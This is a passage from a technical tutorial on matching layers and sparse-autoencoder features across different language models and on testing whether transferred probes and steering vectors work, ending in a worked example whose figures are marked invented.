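$$S_{lm} = \frac{1}{N_l}\,\#\{\,i \text{ in layer } l : \text{the partner of } i \text{ is in layer } m\,\}.$$

A row of this table with a sharp peak suggests a single counterpart, and a wide hump suggests several.

Activation strengths are zero on most tokens, so the correlation between two features depends on the few tokens where at least one is active. If two features are each active on 1,000 of a million tokens, always at the same strength, and share 800 of them, their correlation is about 0.8. The correlation is very unreliable if a feature is active on only five tokens.

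### A transformer and a model without attention

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) applied this method to Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. Mamba has no attention blocks and instead carries a running summary of the text from token to token. The models share a tokenizer, a width (768) and training text, but Pythia has 12 layers and Mamba has 24. The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the residual stream after every layer of both models, then recorded every feature's strength on one million tokens of OpenWebText. Finding all the partners requires computing about 174 billion correlations.

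On average, a Pythia feature had a correlation of 0.74 with its best match, and more than 30% of Pythia features had a match with a correlation above 0.95. The same search among individual neurons found almost no similarity.

For comparison with the 0.74 average for Mamba, the researchers repeated the search in two easier cases. The average was 0.76 against a second Pythia trained from another random seed, and 0.81 against a second set of SAEs trained on the same Pythia. Even with the same model on both sides, the average fell 0.19 short of a perfect match, nearly three quarters of the shortfall with Mamba. Changing the architecture seems to lower the average by only 0.02 more than changing the seed. The true difference may be somewhat larger, because each Pythia feature had twice as many candidates in Mamba (24 SAEs instead of 12), which tends to raise the best score.

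More than 60% of Pythia features matched about equally well in Mamba and in the second Pythia. For 90% of them, the difference between the two correlations was between −0.22 and 0.14. Comparing each feature with its own baseline makes sense because the correlation depends heavily on what the feature responds to. Features with correlations near 1 were mostly simple ones that respond to a single token. More complex features typically scored between 0.3 and 0.8, perhaps because two features can respond to the same theme but most strongly to different examples of it. Features with correlations below 0.2 mostly had no discernible pattern. Correlations also fell from Pythia's early layers to its late ones, so a lower average at a late layer doesn't show that the layer lacks a counterpart.

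Features at Pythia's layer $l$ mostly had partners around Mamba's layer $2l$, as relative depth predicts. Matching layers by their distance from the last layer would predict layer $l+12$, which is far off for early layers. However, this is weaker support for relative depth than it seems, because a Mamba layer does in one block what a Pythia layer does in two. Both models are therefore 24 blocks deep, and partners lie at about the same block in each. The experiment may not show what happens when one model really has more steps than the other.

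The match wasn't exactly proportional. When Wang and colleagues searched from Mamba to Pythia, the first five Mamba layers tended to match Pythia's first two, and the first seven tended to match its first three. Proportional matching would give four and six Mamba layers. The researchers attribute the difference to Mamba devoting a larger share of its layers to simple features. Wolfram and Schein found the opposite deviation between transformers of very different depths, where early layers matched almost one to one. Repeating the Mamba experiment with an RWKV model of similar size gave similar results, with slightly lower correlations.

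### Comparing how the features are arranged

*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) uses correlation only to pair the features, then checks whether the paired features are arranged similarly in both models. For example, if the directions for "king" and "queen" are close together in one model, the directions paired with them should be close together in the other.

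For every pair of layers, they matched each feature of one SAE with its most correlated feature in the other. They then dropped pairs with a correlation below 0.1, pairs in which a feature responded strongly to punctuation, spaces or padding, and pairs that shared no word among their top five tokens. They also dropped features that had the same partner as another feature. Typically about 20% of the pairs remained.

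The researchers put the directions of the remaining pairs into two matrices, one per model, in which each row represented a feature rather than an input. They compared the matrices with SVCCA and with representational similarity analysis (RSA), which computes the distance between every two rows within each matrix and then correlates the two sets of distances. As a baseline, they shuffled the pairs and computed the scores again.

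Scores were highest between middle layers. Layers 2 and 3 of the 6-layer Pythia-70M, counting from 0, were most similar to layers 4 to 7 of the 12-layer Pythia-160M, which are at roughly the same relative depth. The last layer of the smaller model was most similar to late layers of the larger. For the two Gemma models, layer 11 of one and layer 21 of the other had an SVCCA score of 0.70 and an RSA score of 0.195, compared with 0.009 and 0.0004 for shuffled pairs. Relative depth would pair layer 11 with layer 18, but the researchers give layers 11 and 21 only as an example of a high score, so they may not be each other's best match.

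Almost every pair of layers beat the shuffled baseline, except those that included a model's first layer. This shows that the feature pairs hold real information, but it doesn't identify which layers correspond. The scores also depend on how the feature pairs are filtered. For layer 2 of Pythia-70M and layer 3 of Pythia-160M, SVCCA was 0.03 when several features could share a partner and 0.35 when they couldn't. These appear to be the same two layers that Chen and colleagues matched and connected with a linear map.

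Lan and colleagues also compared groups of features with related meanings. Between the two Pythia models, 24 pairs of emotion features scored 0.83 on SVCCA, against 0.15 when the pairs were shuffled, and country features scored 0.72. Between Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B, country features scored only 0.39, which was not significantly better than shuffled pairs. So two layers may match well on one kind of feature but not on another.

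### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder removes the need to pair features after training, because it learns a single dictionary for both models. Each feature has one strength and two directions, one in each model's activation space. For the activations $h_A$ and $h_B$ of the two models on the same token,

$$f_i = \sigma\Bigl(\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(e_i^{A\top} h_A + e_i^{B\top} h_B\bigr) + c_i\Bigr), \qquad h_A \approx b_A + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^A, \qquad h_B \approx b_B + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^B,$$

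where $\sigma$ again sets most strengths to zero. The directions $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$ are a matched pair by construction.

Earlier crosscoder studies mostly compared a model with its own fine-tuned version. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) was the first to use crosscoders to look for differences between models of different architectures. It compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B. Because the tokenizers differ, Jiralerspong and Bricken extended a window of tokens in each model until both windows held the same text, then paired the activations at the last token of each window. If one model reads "1989" as a single token and the other as "198" and "9", the activation at "1989" is paired with the one at "9". This procedure aligned more than 99% of 1,000 test texts.

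Their crosscoders read one layer of each model, so they had to choose the layers beforehand. They used middle layers, such as layer 12 of GPT-OSS-20B and layer 16 of the DeepSeek model. To find out whether another pair of layers would have fitted better, they would have had to train another crosscoder on that pair. Each crosscoder took about 24 hours to train on one GPU. At that rate, covering all 1,092 layer pairs of the two Gemma models would take about three years of GPU time.

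The training objective also favours shared features. Only about 200 features can be active on a token, and together they have to reconstruct both models. Suppose one candidate feature would remove 1.0 units of error from Qwen and none from Llama, while another would remove 0.6 from each. Training favours the shared feature, which removes 1.2 units in total, although it describes Qwen less well. To find features exclusive to one model after training, researchers usually compare the lengths of the two directions:

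$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^A\rVert}{\lVert d_i^A\rVert + \lVert d_i^B\rVert}.$$

A value near 1 means the feature belongs to model A, a value near 0 means it belongs to model B, and 0.5 means they share it equally. In an ordinary crosscoder for Llama and Qwen, the 500 features most skewed towards Llama averaged 0.89, and the 500 most skewed towards Qwen averaged 0.17. Even these features had some role in reconstructing the other model. The same pressure to share features would presumably exist between two badly matched layers, so a large number of shared features is weak evidence that the layers correspond.

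To counter this, Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved a small part of the dictionary for each model, usually 5% of the 131,072 features, and fixed those features' directions in the other model at zero. They tested this design on synthetic data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 were in only one of the two simulated models. It recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder but also wrongly labelled more shared concepts as exclusive. In real models, they found a feature in Qwen for agreeing with Chinese Communist Party narratives, one in Llama for American exceptionalism, and one in GPT-OSS-20B for refusing to reproduce copyrighted material. Steering with each feature changed the corresponding behaviour. However, most features in the reserved parts did not reflect any meaningful difference in behaviour, and the American exceptionalism feature did not appear in every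 training run.

To check that a feature was exclusive to one model, the researchers fitted an affine map between the two models, as Chen and colleagues had done, and used it to map the feature's direction from one to the other. They then steered both models and had a language model rate how similar the results were. But like the crosscoder, this check used activations from only one layer in each model, so a feature could seem exclusive because its counterpart is at a different depth in the other model.

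The shared features can also be used to transfer a steering vector from one model to the other. Jiralerspong and Bricken took the ten shared features whose Llama directions were most similar to a Llama steering vector, then averaged those features' Qwen directions, weighted by similarity. A sycophancy vector built this way made Qwen flatter the user much as the original vector did in Llama, although no single feature had a cosine similarity above 0.38 with the original.

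Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained one dictionary for four models of about a billion parameters each, from different developers. Half the time, training selected the active features using all four models together, and otherwise it used one randomly chosen model, so the finished dictionary works with any single model. Feature strengths correlated 1.8 times as highly across models as those of separately trained SAEs whose features the researchers paired afterwards. Correlations from jointly trained dictionaries need careful interpretation, because features selected using all models together are active together by construction. A rival method had higher correlations than SharedSAE when features were selected this way, but lower ones when they were selected using each model alone. The researchers again assumed which layers to match, reading every model about 85% of the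 way through without tuning this depth. The same method gave different results at middle layers.

### Two SAEs for the same layer

An SAE's features depend on both the layer and how the SAE was trained. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Paulo and Belrose found that identically trained SAEs learn different features. It also reports that Leask and colleagues matched features between SAEs of different sizes and found no standard set that all of them share. A moderate match between two models could therefore reflect differences between the SAEs, the models or both.

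Lan and colleagues' tests on Pythia-70M show how large the effect can be. Two SAEs from the same layer that differed only in their random seed had an average SVCCA score of 0.376, whereas an SAE compared with itself scores 1. They also compared their own SAEs, trained on 100 million tokens, with public ones trained on 8.2 billion tokens of different text. The two sets were similar at layers 1, 3 and 5 but had almost no similarity at layers 2 and 4. Anyone who took these for SAEs of two different models might conclude that layers 2 and 4 have no counterpart.

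SAE quality was probably part of the problem, since the pairing kept only 2–4% of feature pairs for the SAEs trained on less text. On a tiny one-layer model, two SAEs with different seeds scored 0.94. The seed baseline of 0.376 is therefore not an upper limit for Gemma's score of 0.70, which came from different, much better trained SAEs. A baseline is only useful if its SAEs have the same size and quality as those used to compare the models.

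*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that, for two models, about 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 features also appeared in all of the larger SAEs, up to 131,000 features. Between SAEs trained on different data, 25–57% of directions matched under a strict one-to-one rule.

Weakly active features may be the least stable across seeds. Suvorikova and colleagues trained five SAEs with different seeds for each of several small models and measured how much each feature contributed to the disagreement between the SAEs. They ranked features by energy, the average of a feature's squared strength. The strongest features, which held half of the total energy, accounted for 16–29% of the disagreement, while the weakest, which held a tenth of the energy, accounted for 28–40%. The weakest group probably includes many rare, specific features, which are often the ones someone would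 want to find in another model.

### Neighbouring layers and split features

Even with perfectly stable SAEs, a feature may have several equally good partners, because the residual stream passes much of its content on from layer to layer. In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) traced features through the layers of Gemma-2-2B. The residual stream keeps the same coordinates across a model's layers, so they could match features by their SAE weights, without running any text. They rescaled the weights to allow for activations growing with depth, then chose the one-to-one pairing that minimised the total squared distance between the weights. A language model then compared written descriptions of the matched features.

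Starting from layers 10, 12 and 20, the similarity of the descriptions declined gradually but stayed substantial for about five layers. That is nearly a fifth of the model, equivalent to about eight layers in Gemma-2-9B. Small differences in correlation could therefore determine which of several neighbouring layers contains a feature's most correlated partner. Tallying thousands of features reduces this noise, but a single feature's partner doesn't reliably indicate depth.

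Before layer 10, almost none of the matched features had the same meaning. Balagansky and colleagues suspect the cause was the SAEs, whose average number of active features per token varied between 59 and 141 over the first five layers. Matching worked better with SAEs in which this number varied less. Researchers can also train features to persist across layers. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) trained each layer's features to predict the next layer's, which strengthened the correspondence between adjacent layers. Such features may be easier to follow through one model, but they would probably make it harder to tell neighbouring layers apart when matching two models.

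A feature may also have partners that each cover only part of it. A larger model, or just a larger SAE, may have separate features for cats, dogs and horses where a smaller one has a single feature for animals. Suvorikova and colleagues work out what this does to the correlation in an idealised case. If each narrower feature copies the broad one's strength on its own share of the tokens and is silent elsewhere, then

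$$\rho = \sqrt{s},$$

where $s$ is the share of the broad feature's energy that the narrower one covers. (They use a version of the correlation that doesn't subtract the means, which makes little difference for rare features.) With four equal parts, every partner has a correlation of 0.5, even though the larger model represents everything that the smaller one does. If 90% of the feature stays together, the main partner still reaches 0.95, and the part that split off has only 0.32.

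Optimal transport, which Shah and Khosla used to match a layer to several others, can also match a feature to several others. Suvorikova and colleagues compared two SAEs of one small model and found a feature in each that responded to words like "mom" and "dad". On texts about families, the transport plan assigned 98.75% of one feature to the other, but this made up only 54.76% of the second feature. A single correlation would not show that the second feature is broader.

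### Same activity, different effect

Two features can be active on the same tokens and still have different effects. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that, even when two SAEs reading the same layer reconstruct every activation perfectly, a feature from one and a feature from the other can always be active together but have perpendicular directions, or share a direction but never be active together. If the rest of the model responded linearly to the activation, the similarity of two features' effects would equal their correlation multiplied by the cosine similarity of the changes they cause in the output. A high correlation would then be necessary for similar effects, but not sufficient.

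Ognev and colleagues found this gap in real models. A written description that fitted a shared feature in one model mostly fitted it in the others too. But scores for how strongly the features affect each model's output had an average correlation of only 0.48 between models, which the researchers call a partial functional match.

Correlation can also fail to match features that do the same job. Wang and colleagues studied how Mamba continues a repeated sequence, predicting "B" after "A" when "A B" has appeared earlier. Transformers do this with a pair of attention heads. Mamba does it mainly at layer 17, where it stores information about "B" one token later than one might expect. If a feature is active one token later in Mamba than in Pythia, the two will have a low token-by-token correlation even if they serve the same purpose.

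The best-matched features may be the least useful for steering. In Wang and colleagues' results, most of the features with the highest correlations detect a single token, and Ognev and colleagues found that such features never steered any of their models.

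## Testing a layer match before relying on it

Any of these methods can suggest a layer, but a high similarity score doesn't guarantee that a probe or steering vector will work there. Anyone reusing a finding in another model should therefore test the suggested layer first, in a way that suits the finding's intended use.

### Choosing the test by the use

It helps to decide what a layer match will be used for and what score counts as passing before measuring anything. With enough scores to choose from, some pair of layers will look well matched on at least one of them.

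The test for a transferred probe is how accurately it classifies labelled examples, even if the map reconstructs the activations poorly overall. The test for a transferred steering vector is how much it changes the target model's behaviour and whether the output stays coherent. A claim about location, such as "this is decided in the middle layers", needs no map. Testing it means checking whether the scores peak anywhere and how far from the peak they start to fall.

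### A window of layers and separate sets of text

A test should score several layers on each side of the candidate, because the best one may be some distance away. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) moved steering directions from small models to larger ones in the same family. In each model they used the layer where a probe best predicted whether the model was about to propose a harmful action. For Llama, this was layer 26 of 32 in the small model and layer 78 of 80 in the large one, counting from 0. Matching by relative depth would have picked a layer about eleven layers earlier in the large model. For Ministral, the layers were about 65% of the way through the small model and 53% of the way through the large one.

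The directions still transferred, so equal depth isn't essential. But the layers where a probe scores best in each model don't necessarily match, since probe scores are often nearly flat over many layers. A sensible compromise is to score roughly every fourth layer across the target model, then every layer near the best-scoring ones.

The text used to test a match should resemble the text the finding is about, since Sadeghi and Becker's maps fitted neutral text much better than the texts their probes had to classify. The best-matching layers may also change with the text. Sudakov and colleagues' method reconstructed the target's activations less well when it used one fixed layer map for all inputs than when it adjusted the map to each input.

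Building the tool, choosing the layer, choosing the steering strength and measuring the final result each need a separate set of examples. Bonás and colleagues split 108 scenarios into sets of 35, 16, 17 and 40 for these four steps. They kept related requests, with all their translations and repeated answers, in the same set so that no test item was a near copy of one used earlier. Separate sets can still be too small. For one model, the choice of layer was unreliable because the set used to make it contained only two harmful responses, both from one family of requests.

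If the same examples are used to choose the best layer and to measure its accuracy, that layer will tend to look better than it is. Suppose six layers are equally good and each measured accuracy has a standard error of 1.6 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the six measured accuracies will be about 2 points too high on average.

### Four comparisons

A transferred tool's score is hard to interpret without the native tool's score. When Sudakov and colleagues tested probes for detecting wrong trivia answers, their best transferred probes scored 0.69, where 0.5 is guessing. Without the native score, we can't tell whether a weak probe transferred well or a strong one transferred poorly.

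For steering, the control is to add a random vector of the same length as the transferred one. Sending the random vector through the same map, as Vitenko does, is better than drawing one directly in the target's space, because the map tends to send vectors into directions where the target's activations vary most, and steering in those directions may have more effect.

One way to check the map is to shuffle the texts, so that each source activation is paired with a target activation from an unrelated text, and then refit it. The new map should explain almost none of the variance on held-out text. If it explains more, something other than the content of the texts, such as token position, is producing the match.

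A high score can be close to chance. Ognev and colleagues measured how evenly four models used each shared feature, on a scale where 4 means perfectly evenly. They observed 3.88, but shuffling the features among others of similar frequency gave 3.65. The observed value was still higher than the value from any of the 100 shuffles.

The final check is to refit the map and repeat the test with an untrained source model, the same control as in stitching. The untrained model's activations still depend on its input tokens, which may be enough for a task such as telling French from English. If the probe does nearly as well on the untrained model, its accuracy on the trained one is weak evidence that the layers correspond.

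A single ratio can combine these scores:

$$r = \frac{s_{\text{transferred}} - s_{\text{control}}}{s_{\text{native}} - s_{\text{control}}}.$$

The transfer score is 1 if the transferred tool performs as well as the native one and 0 if it does no better than the control. The score becomes unstable when the native tool barely beats the control.

### Replacing the target's activations

To find out whether the target model can use the mapped activations, substitute them for its own at the candidate layer and measure how the next-token loss changes. Ognev and colleagues use a scale that fits this test:

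$$R = \frac{L_{\text{mean}} - L_{\text{mapped}}}{L_{\text{mean}} - L_{\text{own}}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{own}}$ is the target's normal loss, $L_{\text{mapped}}$ is its loss when the mapped activations replace its own, and $L_{\text{mean}}$ is its loss when the same average vector replaces every activation. A score of 1 means that the mapped activations leave the loss unchanged, and 0 means that they do no better than the average vector.

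$R$ tends to be high because it is measured against a model that receives the same vector everywhere, which predicts very badly. When Chen and colleagues joined the 2B Gemma model to the 9B one, the loss was 3.28 instead of 2.36. If using the average vector everywhere gave a loss of 10 (an assumed figure), $R$ would be 0.88, even though the joined network predicted worse than either model alone.

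It is therefore worth also reporting the KL divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_t p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)},$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the target's next-token probabilities with its own and with the mapped activations. The loss depends only on the probability of the token that came next, whereas KL compares the whole distribution. Ognev and colleagues needed both. When they reconstructed one model's activations from another's feature strengths, $R$ averaged 0.94, only about 0.015 below the score with the target's own feature strengths. But KL was 0.45 to 0.65, against 0.27 to 0.32 with the target's own, so the model's predictions had changed much more than $R$ suggested.

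If the source model is the smaller one, compare $L_{\text{mapped}}$ with its own loss too, since the smaller model sets the limit.

### Traps in preparing the activations

**Different tokenizers.** Jiralerspong and Bricken used windows to line up texts, and the few texts that failed were mostly chats (seven of eight for one model pair and seven of nine for the other), although chats made up only about half the data. Curly quotation marks and emoji often caused the failures. When the method fails, it discards the rest of the text, so a few failures can remove the long chats that are most important for a tool.

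*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) instead keeps only the byte positions where both tokenizers end a token. These positions come from the text itself, so an odd character should affect only the tokens around it.

With either method, some tokens have no partner. In a replacement test, the target keeps its own activations at those tokens, and later layers can copy information from them. This makes the match look better than it is, so results should include the share of tokens replaced.

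Jiralerspong and Bricken's procedure skips special tokens, such as the markers that separate turns in a chat. Chen and colleagues also left them out when fitting their maps, which may be why their instruction vectors transferred poorly. A tool that reads a chat model just before it answers often reads one of these tokens. In that case, the map should include chat markers, paired by function because their text differs between models. For example, the marker that ends the user's turn in one model should be paired with the marker that ends it in the other.

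Sudakov and colleagues fitted their maps on only the final token of each input. In these models, a token's activations can't reflect later tokens, so only the final token can reflect the whole input. That suits a probe that judges a whole prompt, but a steering vector usually acts on every token, including those the model generates. A map fitted on final tokens may be wrong for other tokens, so the test should cover the positions where the probe or steering vector will be used.

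**Very large entries.** In some language models, a few entries of the activation vector are much larger than the rest, sometimes by a factor of 100,000. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found them in Llama-2-7B in only two fixed dimensions, at the starting token and the first full stop or line break. Their values hardly depend on the input. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), they appear at one particular layer, and the activations that contain them then keep nearly the same length and direction through later layers.

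If one token in a hundred has an activation ten times as long as the others', it accounts for about half of the total squared length. A map can then seem to explain half the variance just by sending one constant vector to another. Removing special tokens isn't enough, because some models, such as Qwen3-4B, add no starting token. Jiralerspong and Bricken instead ignored any activation more than twice as long as the median of its batch.

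A replacement test should keep the target's own activations at positions where they are very large. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that setting these large entries to zero severely damages a model, while setting them to their average does little harm.

A poor score for a layer match can result from fitting the map on too few samples rather than from pairing the wrong layers. Sudakov and colleagues had about 1,000 training prompts with one activation each, fewer than the number of dimensions in any of their models. One baseline fitted a separate linear regression for every pair of layers. Another used essentially the same pairs, matched by relative depth, but shared one map with a small nonlinear part across all layers. Between models of similar size, the mapped activation closest to a true target activation came from the right prompt 40% of the time with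 separate regressions and 92% with the shared map.

Bonás and colleagues reduced the number of weights instead. They reduced each model's activations to their 256 directions of greatest variance, then fitted a ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) between the reduced activations. For the two Gemma models, this would need about 66,000 weights rather than 8.3 million. However, it discards directions with little variance, which may include the one a probe needs. If refitting the map on half the data noticeably lowers its score on held-out text, more data would probably help.

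### How far a match on web text extends

Most layer matches are found using ordinary web text, and *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, October 2026) shows why they may not hold on other inputs. The study compared 16 models: eight that read text in both directions, such as BERT; two sizes of GPT-2; and six newer models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families with up to 7 billion parameters. It averaged each model's activations over all ordinary tokens in a sentence.

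The three measures of similarity were RSA, Procrustes and linear predictivity, which allows any linear map instead of only a rotation, as Procrustes does. For the last two, the score is the correlation between the mapped and the true activations.

The text was varied by altering 750 natural sentences. Word lists kept the meaningful words but lost the sentence structure. "Jabberwocky" sentences kept the structure but replaced the meaningful words with invented ones, and nonword lists lost both. At the second-to-last layer, RSA was highest for natural sentences. It was still about 0.48 when a single word was replaced with an invented one, but it was 0.38 for word lists, 0.34 for jabberwocky sentences and 0.31 for nonword lists.

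They then repeated the comparison at different relative depths. Natural sentences gave the most similar representations at every depth, and their lead over the three heavily altered kinds of text was larger in later layers than in the first. By Procrustes and linear predictivity, the lead grew until the middle of the network and then stayed about the same. By RSA, it shrank over the earliest layers and then grew until near the output. With a separate set of sentences written by other researchers, nonword lists matched at least as well as sentences in the earliest layers, so the lead there is less certain.

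Code, tables, garbled input and chat markup all lack some of the regularity of ordinary sentences. A match found on web text is most likely to carry over to such text in the first layers and is less dependable from the middle onwards. Wolfram and Schein's results with random strings and instruction prompts are consistent with this. Wu and Khosla compared layers at equal relative depth, so their lower scores may mean either that the models represent unusual text less similarly or that the best-matching layer is at a different depth. Scoring a window of layers on the unusual text would distinguish the two.

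Their other tests show that a good overall score can hide weak agreement about similar texts. RSA was about 0.53 across all pairs of web sentences, but about 0.10 across only the pairs in which one sentence was among the other's nearest 0.5%. Part of that drop is probably mechanical, because distances within a narrow range are harder to rank consistently. Even so, two layers can agree on which texts are about sport and disagree on which of two sports reports is more like a third. A probe that must separate nearly identical texts needs the layers to agree on these finer distinctions.

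In another test, one model read the original sentences and the other read altered ones. Adding or removing a negation cut RSA from 0.43 to 0.18, but swapping who did what to whom hardly changed it. So a high score on ordinary text is weak evidence that two layers agree about who did what to whom. All the texts were in English, and an alteration may change several properties at once, so these results are more useful as warnings about high scores than as a list of what models share.

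### A worked decision for layer 20

Suppose we have a probe at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B that detects questions with a false premise, and a steering vector at the same layer that makes the model point out the false premise. We want to use both in Gemma-2-9B. Relative depth suggests layer 32, and Chen and colleagues' measurement suggests layer 33, so we test layers 30 to 35. We require each transferred tool to keep at least 80% of the native tool's advantage over its control.

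**All the numbers in this example are invented.** Reconstruction is the share of variance that the map explains on held-out questions of this kind. Probe accuracy is measured on 400 further questions, half of which have a false premise. Steering is the percentage-point increase in the share of replies that correct the premise.

| Layer of Gemma-2-9B | Reconstruction | Transferred probe | Native probe | Transferred steering | Native steering |
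|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.44 | 84% | 90% | 19 | 46 |
| 31 | 0.47 | 86% | 91% | 23 | 49 |
| 32 | 0.49 | 88% | 92% | 27 | 52 |
| 33 | 0.50 | 88% | 92% | 29 | 53 |
| 34 | 0.48 | 87% | 92% | 28 | 51 |
| 35 | 0.43 | 85% | 91% | 22 | 47 |

At layer 33, the map fitted on shuffled pairs explains none of the variance. The probe scores 58% on an untrained network, and a random vector sent through the map raises corrections by 4 points.

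The transferred probe keeps 88% of the native advantage, (88 − 58)/(92 − 58), so we accept it at layer 33. Layer 32 or 34 would have done as well, since each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 points. We would confirm the result on new questions, because we used these to compare the layers.

The mapped steering vector keeps only (29 − 4)/(53 − 4), or 51%, of its effect, so we reject it. The native vector works well at the same layer, which suggests that the problem is the map, not the layer. We rebuild the vector from the 9B model's own activations at layer 33. If the native vector had also failed throughout the window, we would have searched other layers first.

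If the finding had been that the 2B model detects false premises at layer 20, we would give the match as a band, "around layers 31 to 34" (74% to 81% of the way through), because the scores don't support a single layer. Even for the band, we would need scores from well outside the window, because probe accuracy falls so little at the window's edges that it might be nearly as high at layer 25.
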